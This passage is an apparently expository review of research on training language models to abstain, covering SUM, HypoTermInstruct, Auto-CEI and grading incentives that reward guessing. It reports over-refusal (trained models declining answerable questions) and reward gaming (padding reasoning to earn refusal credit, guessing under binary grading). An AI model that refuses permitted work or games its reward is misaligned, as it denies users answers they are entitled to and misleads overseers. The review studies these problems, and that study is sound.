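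The 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly learned to abstain when 10% of the training problems were spoiled. With 30% spoiled, its average refusal rate on the three unanswerable sets reached about 90%, and its accuracy on the answerable sets stayed near its peak of about 49%. Llama's average accuracy, by contrast, fell from 36% with no spoiled problems to 25% when they made up half the mixture, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's stayed between 50% and 53% throughout. No single proportion suited every model, and Song and colleagues suggest that later work could adjust the balance during training.

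### Faulty questions and one-sided tests

Two of the three authors checked 300 random samples of the generated problems and judged that about 87% of o3-mini's were properly unanswerable. The figure for GPT-4o was 67%, often because its problems still had answers or contained an obvious flaw. At o3-mini's rate, the 10% mixture contains roughly 500 faulty problems out of 4,000. When a faulty problem still has an answer, training rewards the model for declining to answer but not for solving it.

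The 87% is itself uncertain. The reviewers' Cohen's kappa was 0.52, which usually counts as moderate agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They settled their differences by discussion, but some problems are evidently hard to classify even for people with the right training. One of the paper's printed examples is also doubtful. In it, a clock's hands form an angle at 2:15, and the solver must find "the previous angle". A reader could reasonably take that to mean the angle just mentioned, which is 22.5 degrees. The SUM test set should be more reliable than the training data because people verified all 246 of its problems.

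The SelfAware result has a different weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced that dataset, which has 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones. Song and colleagues used only the unanswerable questions, and all five of their answerable tests were mathematical or scientific. A model that had learned to decline everything except mathematical and scientific problems could have scored about 90% on SelfAware, because only about a tenth of its unanswerable questions are maths problems. So the rise from 9% to 99% may come in large part from a tendency to refuse ordinary factual questions too, which they didn't test.

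SelfAware is also an odd test of factual knowledge. When Yin and colleagues classified 100 of its unanswerable questions, 27 were matters of taste, such as whether you would rather be shot into space or explore the deepest sea, and 23 were philosophical. Many of the unanswerable questions are also recognisable by their style. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that a classifier using only word frequencies could separate SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even a test that used both groups might therefore reward a model for recognising the wording.

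Liang and colleagues measured over-refusal on a test that covers reading, world knowledge and medicine as well as mathematics. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on examples of good abstention, then applied GRPO to SUM problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. Their reward subtracts a point for declining an answerable problem, and gives full marks for declining an unanswerable one only if the model also identifies what is missing.

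| Model | Unanswerable, declined | Answerable, declined | Answerable, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4 | 18.8 | 48.8 |
| Trained without the penalty | 82.4 | 36.2 | 46.1 |
| Trained with the penalty | 68.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |

With the penalty, the model became far better at declining unanswerable questions and only slightly more likely to decline answerable ones. Without it, needless refusals nearly doubled. Song and colleagues' rule has no such penalty, so their models may have had the same problem, though their main mixture contained fewer unanswerable questions. SelfAware also seems to be an easy test, since the untrained model already declined 82.3% of its unanswerable questions but only 9.4% of those in the broader test. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test not used in training, the trained model's correct refusals rose modestly, from 30.0% to 40.1%.

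Another possible weakness is that Song and colleagues ended every prompt, in training and testing, by inviting the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Users seldom write that. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained on SUM problems among other data, and in one experiment they put the invitation in only half of the training prompts. When they removed it from all the test prompts, the model stopped declining, and its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend putting the invitation in the system message. A developer can easily do that, but the result means that the model had learned to follow an instruction rather than to be cautious in general.

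### Questions about things that don't exist

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, make questions unanswerable by putting invented terms in them. They object to methods that teach a model to decline questions about the particular facts it got wrong, because the model may learn which questions to avoid without learning to recognize when it lacks knowledge. No model should have knowledge of an invented term, so the same questions can be used with any model.

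The HypoTermInstruct dataset uses 676 invented terms, selected from 909 by removing any that appeared in Google, Bing or Brave, or in Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models. Llama-3.1-405B then wrote questions that combine an invented term with a real one, such as how bad publicity affects a company's reputation during an "information cascade flux". Three large models wrote the answers from prompts that identified the unknown term. A good answer explains publicity and then states that the model has no information about the flux. The 11,151 questions include some with only real terms, so that a model is also trained to answer normally.

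The experiment was unusually well controlled. The control training set had 68,856 examples from seven general-purpose datasets. For the comparison set, the researchers replaced 13% of these with an equal number of HypoTermInstruct examples. They fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models on both sets, with 100 random combinations of settings per version, which gave 800 runs in 400 matched pairs. The test questions came from topics absent from training. An answer passed if it mentioned both terms, admitted that the invented one was unknown and didn't deny the real one.

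The table gives the median change, in percentage points, from adding HypoTermInstruct. "Biographies" refers to FActScore, the share of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports. "General knowledge" refers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Model | Invented terms | Biographies | General knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
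| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma-3-4B base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma-3-4B instruct | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

Gemma improved a great deal on invented terms, while Llama barely improved. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that training spread the new behaviour thinly across Llama's small set of trainable parameters but concentrated it in one place in Gemma. It's difficult to know which model is typical when only two kinds were tested.

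The side effects were small. General knowledge scores fell by about a third of a point, and the drop was statistically significant for only two of the four versions. Safety scores fell significantly in the base versions. The researchers attribute this to the lack of examples of refusing harmful requests in the data, so a model learns to be as helpful as possible whenever it recognises the subject. Llama also became slightly worse at following instructions, but the change was significant only in its base version.

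Over-refusal hardly increased. On questions with only real terms, explicit refusals rose by 0.1 to 1.8 points, but answers that ignored the terms became rarer, and the share of substantive answers rose by 0.9 to 2.3 points. This is better evidence than Song and colleagues offer, although the questions had the same format as the training data. *HypoTermQA* (2024), which introduced the original benchmark, had found a trade-off in most existing models, with those that catch invented terms also tending to reject real ones.

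The biography scores, which matter more for everyday use, rose by less than a point. In the most favourable pair of runs, both models wrongly called the singer Liam Payne an actor. The control model then invented a film career for him, and under 10% of its 49 claims were supported. The other model didn't build on the mistake and stopped after 12 claims, 83% of which were supported. Such cases can't have been common, given the small median gain.

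Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel also argue that the training leaves the model's knowledge intact. In the trained models, the direction that separates real terms from invented ones is almost perpendicular to the direction that separates easy questions from hard ones, with a cosine of 0.02 or less. This is weak support, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are typically about as close to perpendicular.

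### Unanswerable and unknown

Nobody can solve a maths problem spoiled by a missing condition until someone restores that condition. Noticing the gap takes careful reading, since it is in the problem itself. Kalai's birthday does have an answer, but DeepSeek-V3 didn't know it. To recognise that, a model has to do something like checking its memory, because the wording of the question doesn't indicate whether a particular model has stored the date. SelfAware also asks whether we are alone in the universe. Kirichenko and colleagues class such questions as "answer unknown", since no extra detail would make them answerable.

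Tests of abstention often fail to make this distinction clearly. Yin and colleagues count a question as answerable if Wikipedia contains the answer, and assume that a model has probably learned it. But GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of those questions correctly in their experiment. A model that could reliably identify the questions it would get wrong should have declined many of them, and a test that counts every such refusal as an error would penalise it.

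Nobody can say what an invented term like "information cascade flux" means, but a model can discover this only by failing to recognise the term, much as it would with an obscure real person. HypoTermInstruct is therefore a more plausible way than SUM to teach models to recognise their own ignorance. This makes the small improvement in biographies more disappointing, because there the models had to apply the lesson to real people.

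Song and colleagues cite SelfAware as evidence that SUM teaches models to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, but SelfAware's unanswerable questions are unanswerable for everybody. The reward rule is a better reason to expect that learning to decline spoiled problems carries over, to some extent, to problems the model can't solve. Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance that a problem has been spoiled and would solve it only 5% of the time if it hadn't. Declining earns 0.10 points on average, and answering earns 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045. The model therefore gains by declining problems that are merely too hard for it, though this incentive would also make it give up on problems it sometimes gets right. Other researchers change the scoring directly, giving credit for declining questions the model doesn't know the answer to.

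Evidence from models' internal states is unclear. Kamiński and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the states of six open models to detect unanswerable questions. A probe trained on one set of unanswerable maths problems worked on another, with scores of 0.77 to 0.97. A probe trained on SelfAware scored close to chance on SUM, at 0.46 to 0.57, which suggests that models represent questions with missing information differently from questions nobody knows the answer to. But when the researchers removed the part of the signal that word choice could predict, this score rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They regard the matter as unresolved, and their experiment didn't include answerable questions whose answers the model hadn't learned.

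Some results point to transfer in the opposite direction. *BARREL* (2025) reports that models that had learned to admit ignorance on factual questions declined over 96% of 500 unanswerable questions from SelfAware. In *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), Llama-3-8B identified 98.1% of these questions after training to decline questions it had got wrong, and Qwen3-8B identified 82.6%. Like Song and colleagues' scores, these are limited because a model that declined every question would get full marks.

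Testing a model on both answerable and unanswerable questions shows whether it refuses indiscriminately. Becker and colleagues use UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of each, with false premises or invented concepts in the unanswerable ones. A model that refuses everything would decline all the unanswerable questions, but only half of its refusals would be justified. However, the questions a model should refuse in this benchmark are all ones that nobody can answer. A more direct test would train a model only on problems made unanswerable, then compare how often it declines ordinary trivia questions it can and can't answer. None of these studies ran such a test, which would require first finding out what the model knows.

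## The view that training should follow the limit of the model's ability

Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration (Auto-CEI), which Zhao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, aims to train a model to answer questions within its ability and say "I don't know" to those beyond it. Every training question has a correct answer, but some are too hard for the model. The model attempts each question many times, which shows what it can do. Its successes and failures then shape which questions it learns to answer and which it learns to decline.

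A model that learns early in training to decline ten-step problems may keep declining them after it has become able to solve them. Zhao and colleagues call this form of over-refusal "laziness". Their remedy is the adjustable reward described in the first section, which credits "I don't know" only after enough reasoning steps and leaves the questions and their order unchanged.

Errors accumulate across steps, so this view assumes that the number of steps a problem needs indicates both how hard the problem is and where the model's limit lies.

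### R-Tuning, the starting point

Expert iteration can only select from answers the model already gives, so Auto-CEI has to start from a model that sometimes declines to answer. It gets one through an earlier method, *R-Tuning*. Like Prereq-Tune, R-Tuning was meant to address the concern that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model each training question once, then fine-tuned it on the correct answer to every question, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong.

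Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by ranking each model's answers from most to least confident and averaging the precision as they added less confident answers. On MMLU subjects covered in training, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 68.9 with their method and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. Two smaller models gained less than a point.

Zhao and colleagues change one part of this. They first fine-tune the model on worked solutions, then sample 16 answers to each question. They keep the wrong answers, including their reasoning, but add to each "Sorry, I am not sure if I answer the question correctly" and a warning about possible mistakes. They then fine-tune the original model on all the answers, and repeat the procedure if the resulting model declines fewer than 25% of the validation questions.

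Declining is unusual here because the model writes a complete attempt and then withdraws it, which lets researchers check whether the withdrawn answer was right. Training also teaches the model to reproduce faulty reasoning, as long as an admission follows.

### How the algorithm works

Starting from the R-Tuned model, Auto-CEI repeats these steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each training question.
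2. A program scores them. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer with no admission earns −1, and a refusal earns something in between that depends on its number of steps.
3. The program draws a new set of answers to each question from the 16, favouring those with higher rewards.
4. It adds the new set to the original 16 and deletes the wrong answers. The trainer fine-tunes the original model on what remains, and the resulting model goes back to step 1.
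5. Once performance on a validation set stops changing, which took about three rounds, the algorithm adjusts the reward for refusals and runs the earlier steps again.

A refusal after n steps earns

(1 − e^(−c₂(n − c₁))) / (1 + e^(−c₂(n − c₁))).

The threshold c₁ is the number of steps at which a refusal earns a reward of zero. It starts at the average length of the initial model's answers. The constant c₂ sets how steeply the reward rises with length, and the researchers choose it so that a refusal two standard deviations longer than average earns 0.9. Suppose the average is 10 steps and the standard deviation is 3. The first row below shows the rewards at the start, and the second shows them if the algorithm later raises the threshold to 13.

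| Steps before declining | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, threshold at 10 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Reward, threshold at 13 | −0.90 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |

Raising the threshold lowers the reward for a refusal of any given length, so the model has to write a longer one to get the same reward.

In step 3, the chance of drawing an answer with reward r is proportional to e^(r/τ). The "temperature" τ equals the accuracy of the first fine-tuned model, kept between 0.4 and 0.7, and a higher value makes the draw more even. Suppose τ is 0.4, the threshold is 10, and a question has four answers: a correct one, a 16-step refusal, a 7-step refusal and a wrong one. Their chances on each draw are about 55%, 43%, 1% and 0.4%. The long refusal is almost as likely as the correct answer, while the short one is rarely drawn. But step 4 adds back the original answers, so the short refusal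 still appears once in the training data, and training discourages giving up early less than the rewards alone would.

The algorithm searches for the best threshold by hill climbing. It tries a slightly higher or lower value of c₁, runs expert iteration again, and keeps the change if the model scores better on the validation set. It stops when neither neighbouring value improves the score. In the example, the search would move in steps of 0.5 between 4 and 16. Hill climbing finds the best value only if the score has a single peak, which Zhao and colleagues assume.

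The score to be maximised is

f = (1 − λ) × precision + λ × (1 − abstention rate).

With λ at 0.2, the value used in the main experiments, one extra point of precision offsets four extra points of abstention. For the invented models in the first section, f would be 0.62 for the starting model, 0.53 for the one that withholds answers at random and 0.68 for the one that withholds mostly wrong answers, which is a sensible ranking. But a model that answered only 1% of questions, all correctly, would score 0.80, well above Auto-CEI's own 0.575 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Because f doesn't rule out a model that refuses almost every question, the method depends on the search starting from a reasonable model and moving in small steps.

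λ determines where the search stops but doesn't affect the training at a given threshold. A developer who minds refusals more than errors can raise λ. With λ at 0.5, the model declined 5.9% of Blocksworld puzzles, down from 18.3%. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 79.3%, but precision fell from 91.5% to 84.3%.

### Results on logic, maths and planning

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, the block-stacking puzzles of Blocksworld, and BoardgameQA, where the model must decide whether a statement follows from a set of sometimes conflicting rules. In BoardgameQA, "unknown" is the correct answer when the rules don't settle the question, and the program scores it as an answer, not a refusal.

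Zhao and colleagues compared Auto-CEI with plain expert iteration, which produces a model that never declines to answer, and with R-Tuning applied either to the supervised model or after expert iteration. They also tested reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), which they implemented as preference training. This training favors a correct answer over a wrong one, and favors a refusal only when all 16 sampled answers are wrong. The figures are percentages, and the share of wrong answers is calculated by subtraction.

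| Task | Method | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA | Expert iteration | 67.8 | 0 | 32.2 | 67.8 |
| BoardgameQA | R-Tuning | 55.2 | 31.3 | 13.5 | 80.4 |
| BoardgameQA | Expert iteration, then R-Tuning | 57.8 | 28.5 | 13.7 | 80.8 |
| BoardgameQA | RLKF | 49.3 | 9.0 | 41.7 | 54.2 |
| BoardgameQA | Auto-CEI | 59.7 | 29.4 | 10.9 | 84.5 |
| MATH | Expert iteration | 42.0 | 0 | 58.0 | 42.0 |
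| MATH | R-Tuning | 19.5 | 67.9 | 12.6 | 60.7 |
| MATH | Expert iteration, then R-Tuning | 29.6 | 47.0 | 23.4 | 55.8 |
| MATH | RLKF | 40.0 | 5.1 | 54.8 | 42.2 |
| MATH | Auto-CEI | 35.6 | 36.1 | 28.4 | 55.6 |
| Blocksworld | Expert iteration | 71.0 | 0 | 29.0 | 71.0 |
| Blocksworld | R-Tuning | 38.5 | 57.5 | 4.0 | 90.7 |
| Blocksworld | Expert iteration, then R-Tuning | 67.9 | 27.7 | 4.4 | 94.0 |
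| Blocksworld | RLKF | 35.2 | 8.2 | 56.6 | 38.1 |
| Blocksworld | Auto-CEI | 74.8 | 18.3 | 6.9 | 91.5 |

Auto-CEI made far fewer errors than plain expert iteration on all three tasks. On MATH, precision rose from 42.0% to 55.6% while accuracy fell from 42.0% to 35.6%, and the model declined 36.1% of the problems. It lost one correct answer for every 4.6 errors avoided on MATH, and one for every 2.6 on BoardgameQA. Accuracy on Blocksworld rose by 3.7 points, but the test had only 500 problems, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

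Expert iteration followed by R-Tuning is a harder comparison for Auto-CEI because that model can also decline to answer. On BoardgameQA, Auto-CEI gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. On MATH, the two had almost the same precision, but Auto-CEI answered 11% more of the problems and got slightly over half of those right. On Blocksworld, Auto-CEI's rate of correct answers was about seven points higher and its rate of wrong answers two and a half points higher, and f was 0.896 for both. Auto-CEI therefore clearly improved on one task and struck a different balance between answering and declining on the other two. Most people would probably prefer its balance on Blocksworld.

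The comparison with RLKF provides little evidence because Zhao and colleagues' version of RLKF did worse than supervised fine-tuning on two of the three tasks. On Blocksworld, the trained model ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one only 30% of the time, worse than guessing. They attribute this to the length of the answers and the small dataset.

The best result came from a further test on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which Zhao and colleagues tested only on BoardgameQA. Auto-CEI got 75.0% of the questions right and 5.2% wrong, and declined 19.8%. Plain expert iteration got 75.5% right and 24.5% wrong, so Auto-CEI avoided nearly four fifths of the errors and lost only half a percentage point in correct answers.

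### What the disowned answers reveal

Over-refusal is easier to measure here than in most studies because the model still writes an answer before declining. On MATH, 9.9% of the answers that Auto-CEI withdrew were correct, compared with 12.7% for expert iteration followed by R-Tuning. As a share of all questions, Auto-CEI withdrew a correct answer about 3.6% of the time on BoardgameQA, 3.6% on MATH and 4.9% on Blocksworld, compared with 4.7%, 6.0% and 11.4% for the other method. Auto-CEI was therefore more selective, which is good evidence that the model had learned something about its own limits.

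The same figures also weaken Zhao and colleagues' claim that Auto-CEI improves the model's reasoning, which they base on it solving more problems than the R-Tuned model it started from. Including correct answers that the models themselves rejected, Auto-CEI solved about 39% of the MATH problems and the R-Tuned model about 29%. But plain expert iteration, which has no incentive for longer attempts, solved 42%. It also solved more on BoardgameQA, with about 68% against 63% for Auto-CEI. Auto-CEI solved more only on Blocksworld, with about 80% against 71%. Much of the recovery from R-Tuning may therefore come from expert iteration.

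### Do harder problems need more steps?

Zhao and colleagues defend their assumption with an argument from computational complexity. They compare each reasoning step to a basic computer operation, and say that harder problems take more operations. They concede that some hard problems have short solutions, but say that finding those solutions can still take a long search.

That argument applies best when the model writes out its search. But in their Blocksworld format, the model writes only the moves of the final plan and the conditions that permit each one, so the number of steps measures the length of the plan rather than the work of finding it.

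They also checked the assumption on MATH and report a correlation of 0.349 between difficulty and the number of steps. The correlation is highly statistically significant because the dataset is large, but it is weak, since the number of steps accounts for only about 12% of the variation in difficulty.

Later benchmarks that control the number of necessary steps give mixed support. In *LongReasonArena* (2025), accuracy fell as the expected number of steps rose, and the fitted relationship explained over 96% of the variation for strong reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) used chains of simple if-then deductions over random symbols, and most of its sixteen open models were still reliable at 128 steps. At that length, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 3 27B made no errors, and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 was right 85% of the time, which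 implies about 99.9% accuracy per step if errors are independent. More steps may make a problem harder within one family of problems, but the kind of step also matters, and a long chain of easy deductions can be well within a model's ability.

### Is the length of an attempt a good guide?

Auto-CEI counts the steps the model wrote, which can differ from the number the problem needs, particularly when the attempt failed. It therefore matters more whether a long response is likely to be wrong than whether the problem needs many steps.

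On average it is. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong attempt was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one across four benchmarks, one of them the trivia set TriviaQA. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that longer reasoning goes with lower accuracy and also with lower stated confidence, most noticeably in DeepSeek-R1. Zhao and colleagues' own results point the same way, since the error rates of supervised fine-tuning and plain expert iteration rose steeply with length. (They also show that Auto-CEI declined more often as its answers got longer. That is weaker evidence, because the reward favours long refusals and could have produced the pattern by itself.)

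Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested how well the length of a model's reasoning trace separates right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a shorter trace than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Across ten datasets, trace length worked about as well as asking a reasoning model how confident it was, and it remained informative after they adjusted for problem difficulty. It was of little use for ordinary models that hadn't had reasoning training.

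That would be a problem for Auto-CEI, which Zhao and colleagues tested on ordinary models. But Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that answer format matters more than training. On 500 MATH problems, length scored between 0.84 and 0.93 in all eight models, and the highest score came from Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training. On multiple-choice tests, the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. Length also lost more of its value than most other signals when Althoubi moved from MATH to other benchmarks. The assumption therefore looks fairly safe for the maths problems but less safe for BoardgameQA, which has only three possible answers.

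Even on maths, a long answer means different things for different models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sorted each model's answers to MATH problems into tenths by length. The table compares each model's accuracy in its best tenth and its longest tenth.

| Model | Best tenth (%) | Longest tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93 | 44 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91 | 24 |
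| QwQ-32B | 93 | 73 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 100 | 84 |

For the first two models, an unusually long attempt is a sign of trouble. But Qwen3's longest attempts were more accurate than those in most of its middle tenths, so a rule that treated length as a sign of failure would make it decline many problems it had solved. DeepSeek-R1 would lose correct answers too, because nearly half of its longest attempts succeeded. *U-Space* similarly concludes that length is informative across many answers but not sufficient to judge a single one.

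*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the length of a model's response is an unreliable measure of how hard a problem is for the model, because length partly reflects what is hard for people. The experiment used competition problems with difficulty scores based on students' results. GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them comfortably, and the link strengthened when the model had more room to reason.

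In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch to solve mazes, using the written steps of a standard search algorithm, so they knew exactly how much work each maze required. On mazes generated in the same way as the training data, the length of the model's output roughly followed the work required, but on some other kinds of maze there was no such relationship. When they removed all the walls, which makes the task trivial, the model found a valid path in only 5 of 100 cases and sometimes kept writing until it ran out of space. They conclude that length reflects how familiar a problem is more than how hard it is. A small maze-solver may not behave like a large language model, but if the same is true of Llama, the threshold that Auto-CEI learns would be most reliable on problems resembling its training data.

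Auto-CEI's boundary also depends on whether the model answers correctly, so the role of length doesn't make it arbitrary. The program compares each answer with the true one and discards those that are wrong. Only refusals remain to train on if the model never solves a question, while correct answers dominate if it solves the question often. Success and failure therefore determine much of where the limit falls, and length mainly affects how early the model may give up.

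### Does the reward encourage padding?

The other concern is that a model could earn the reward for a long attempt just by writing more. In the worked example, a refusal earns 0.9 after 16 steps and 0.98 after 19. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so a model with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average by answering. Answering therefore beats refusing only when p is above 50% at 10 steps, 81% at 13 and 95% at 16. A model that maximised this reward would make a lengthy attempt at most problems that are at all difficult, and then refuse to answer.

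Expert iteration limits the damage because it doesn't maximise the reward perfectly. It deletes wrong answers instead of making them less probable, and it can only choose among attempts the model has already made. Raising the threshold also reduces the credit for a long refusal, and the score f penalises a model that declines too often. Still, the reward doesn't distinguish useful work from filler. The program counts steps by the word "Since" in Blocksworld and by a full stop followed by a new line in the other two tasks, so splitting the same reasoning across more lines would raise the count on MATH.

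There is good evidence that models pad their reasoning even without such an incentive. Zhai and colleagues cut off correct reasoning at successive points and forced the model to answer. In four reasoning models, 61% to 93% of the steps were unnecessary by this test. In six of the eight model-benchmark combinations, at least half of the correct attempts needed only their first step. This suggests the models could often have answered with hardly any written reasoning.

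They also prove that rewarding correctness alone leads to padding. In their simplified setting, a problem requires a fixed number of successful advances, and each attempt to advance may fail. Without a penalty for extra steps, no policy that stops after a finite time on average is optimal, because it would do better to keep trying whenever it hadn't yet succeeded. They therefore subtract a small amount from the reward for every step. Auto-CEI instead increases the reward for a refusal with each additional step.

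Zhao and colleagues expect longer attempts to be productive, since a model that keeps going may recover from a mistake. They cite research in which more reasoning at the time of answering improved accuracy, but that doesn't mean a longer attempt at a given problem is a better one. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that for a fixed question, accuracy first rises with length and then falls. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that choosing the shortest of several attempts at the same question improved accuracy on maths benchmarks by 2.2 to 15.7 points over choosing at random. These were reasoning models whose attempts run to thousands of words, so they may have passed the point where extra length helps. Llama's solutions are much shorter and may not have reached it.

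Comparing the length and content of refusals before and after training would be a direct check for padding. Zhao and colleagues publish a histogram of Auto-CEI's response lengths on MATH but not this comparison, so the amount of padding is unknown. When disowned answers are counted, plain expert iteration solved more problems than Auto-CEI on MATH and BoardgameQA, so there is little sign that longer attempts helped on either.

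### Where the method applies

Zhao and colleagues restrict their claims to difficult reasoning problems whose complexity shows in the number of steps. They say R-Tuning already works well on easier sets such as GSM8K and leaves little to improve. The restriction also excludes most factual recall. A model that doesn't know Kalai's birthday can't deduce it, and requiring a longer attempt before "I don't know" would only give it more room to invent something.

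They acknowledge two other limits. The model sometimes declines when its answer is right, as the disowned answers show. Training is also slow because each new threshold requires another run of expert iteration, although they consider this extra training small compared with building the original model.

They describe step counting as a simple first choice and suggest replacing it with a model's own predictions of difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues offer one candidate, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal state before it writes anything to predict whether it will succeed. Padding therefore can't affect the predictions, which were better than the students' difficulty scores at identifying the problems the model would fail. But the signal weakened as the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B on maths, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.78 at the lowest reasoning setting to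 0.64 at the highest.

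## The view that the reward matters more than the tasks

Auto-CEI keeps its questions fixed and adjusts the model's reward for declining to answer them. Other researchers go further and treat the scoring rule as the main reason hallucination persists, and changing it as the main remedy. If "I don't know" earns nothing and a guess sometimes earns a point, the model scores higher on average by guessing, and better questions won't change that.

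The best-known version of the argument is in the preprint with the birthday example, which researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech released in September 2025. Kalai and colleagues published a revised version of the preprint in *Nature* in April 2026.

### Why guessing pays

The argument begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that matches its training text well will state some falsehoods even if the text contains none. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of them wrong.

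Later training could remove these errors by teaching the model to decline. The second half of the argument explains why it often fails to, and it has three formal premises:

1. The grader gives every response either 1 or 0.
2. Every form of "I don't know" gets 0.
3. At least one possible answer gets 1, although the model may not know which.

When a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, the same as declining, declining is never the best response. Whatever the model believes, some answer has a chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero. Even a random guess at Kalai's birthday has an expected score of 1/365 of a point.

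The argument also relies on the empirical premise that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by their effect on test scores, so the scoring of tests shapes the models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the preprint examines grade answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination. The argument doesn't need the premise about developers for reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, because there the score directly trains the model.

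The third premise limits the argument to questions that have answers. On the maths problems that SUM made unanswerable, the grader gives the point for "I don't know", so declining is the best response. Changing the tasks can therefore change the incentive, but only by adding unanswerable questions.

The proof also establishes which behavior is optimal, but training may not produce that behavior. If a model picks a birthday at random in each of eight GRPO rollouts, the chance that at least one is right is only about 2%. Otherwise, every rollout scores 0, whether it guesses or declines, and the model learns nothing from the question. A model probably learns to guess on questions where guesses succeed more often, then carries the habit over to birthdays.

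### The answering threshold

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k. A model with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average by answering. This is above zero only when

p > k / (1 + k).

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. (The preprint pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, which contradicts its own formula. The *Nature* version has 3.)

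The table applies these penalties to the SimpleQA results from the first section for o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined to answer far more often. Scores are per 100 questions.

| Penalty | Threshold | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 | 0 |

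Any penalty above about 0.04 puts the newer model ahead. But with a penalty of 1 or more, both models would do better by never answering.

An equivalent rule gives k/(1 + k) points for declining and nothing for an error. In GRPO the two rules have the same effect, because shifting or rescaling every reward leaves the advantages unchanged.

No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity. They propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors are harmless and decline when they are serious.

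The test used the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA and involved no training. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they agreed, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it declined to answer. The table shows average scores before and after adding this check.

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
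|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's plain accuracy score, which supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting such methods. A penalty of 1 reversed this, even when the question didn't mention the penalty. The small gains in the third column come from a different procedure, in which the stated rule was to always guess and the model chose the better of its two answers and never declined.

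Stating the rule didn't make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining everything. A model given the rule may still overestimate its chance of being right, and correcting that probably takes training.

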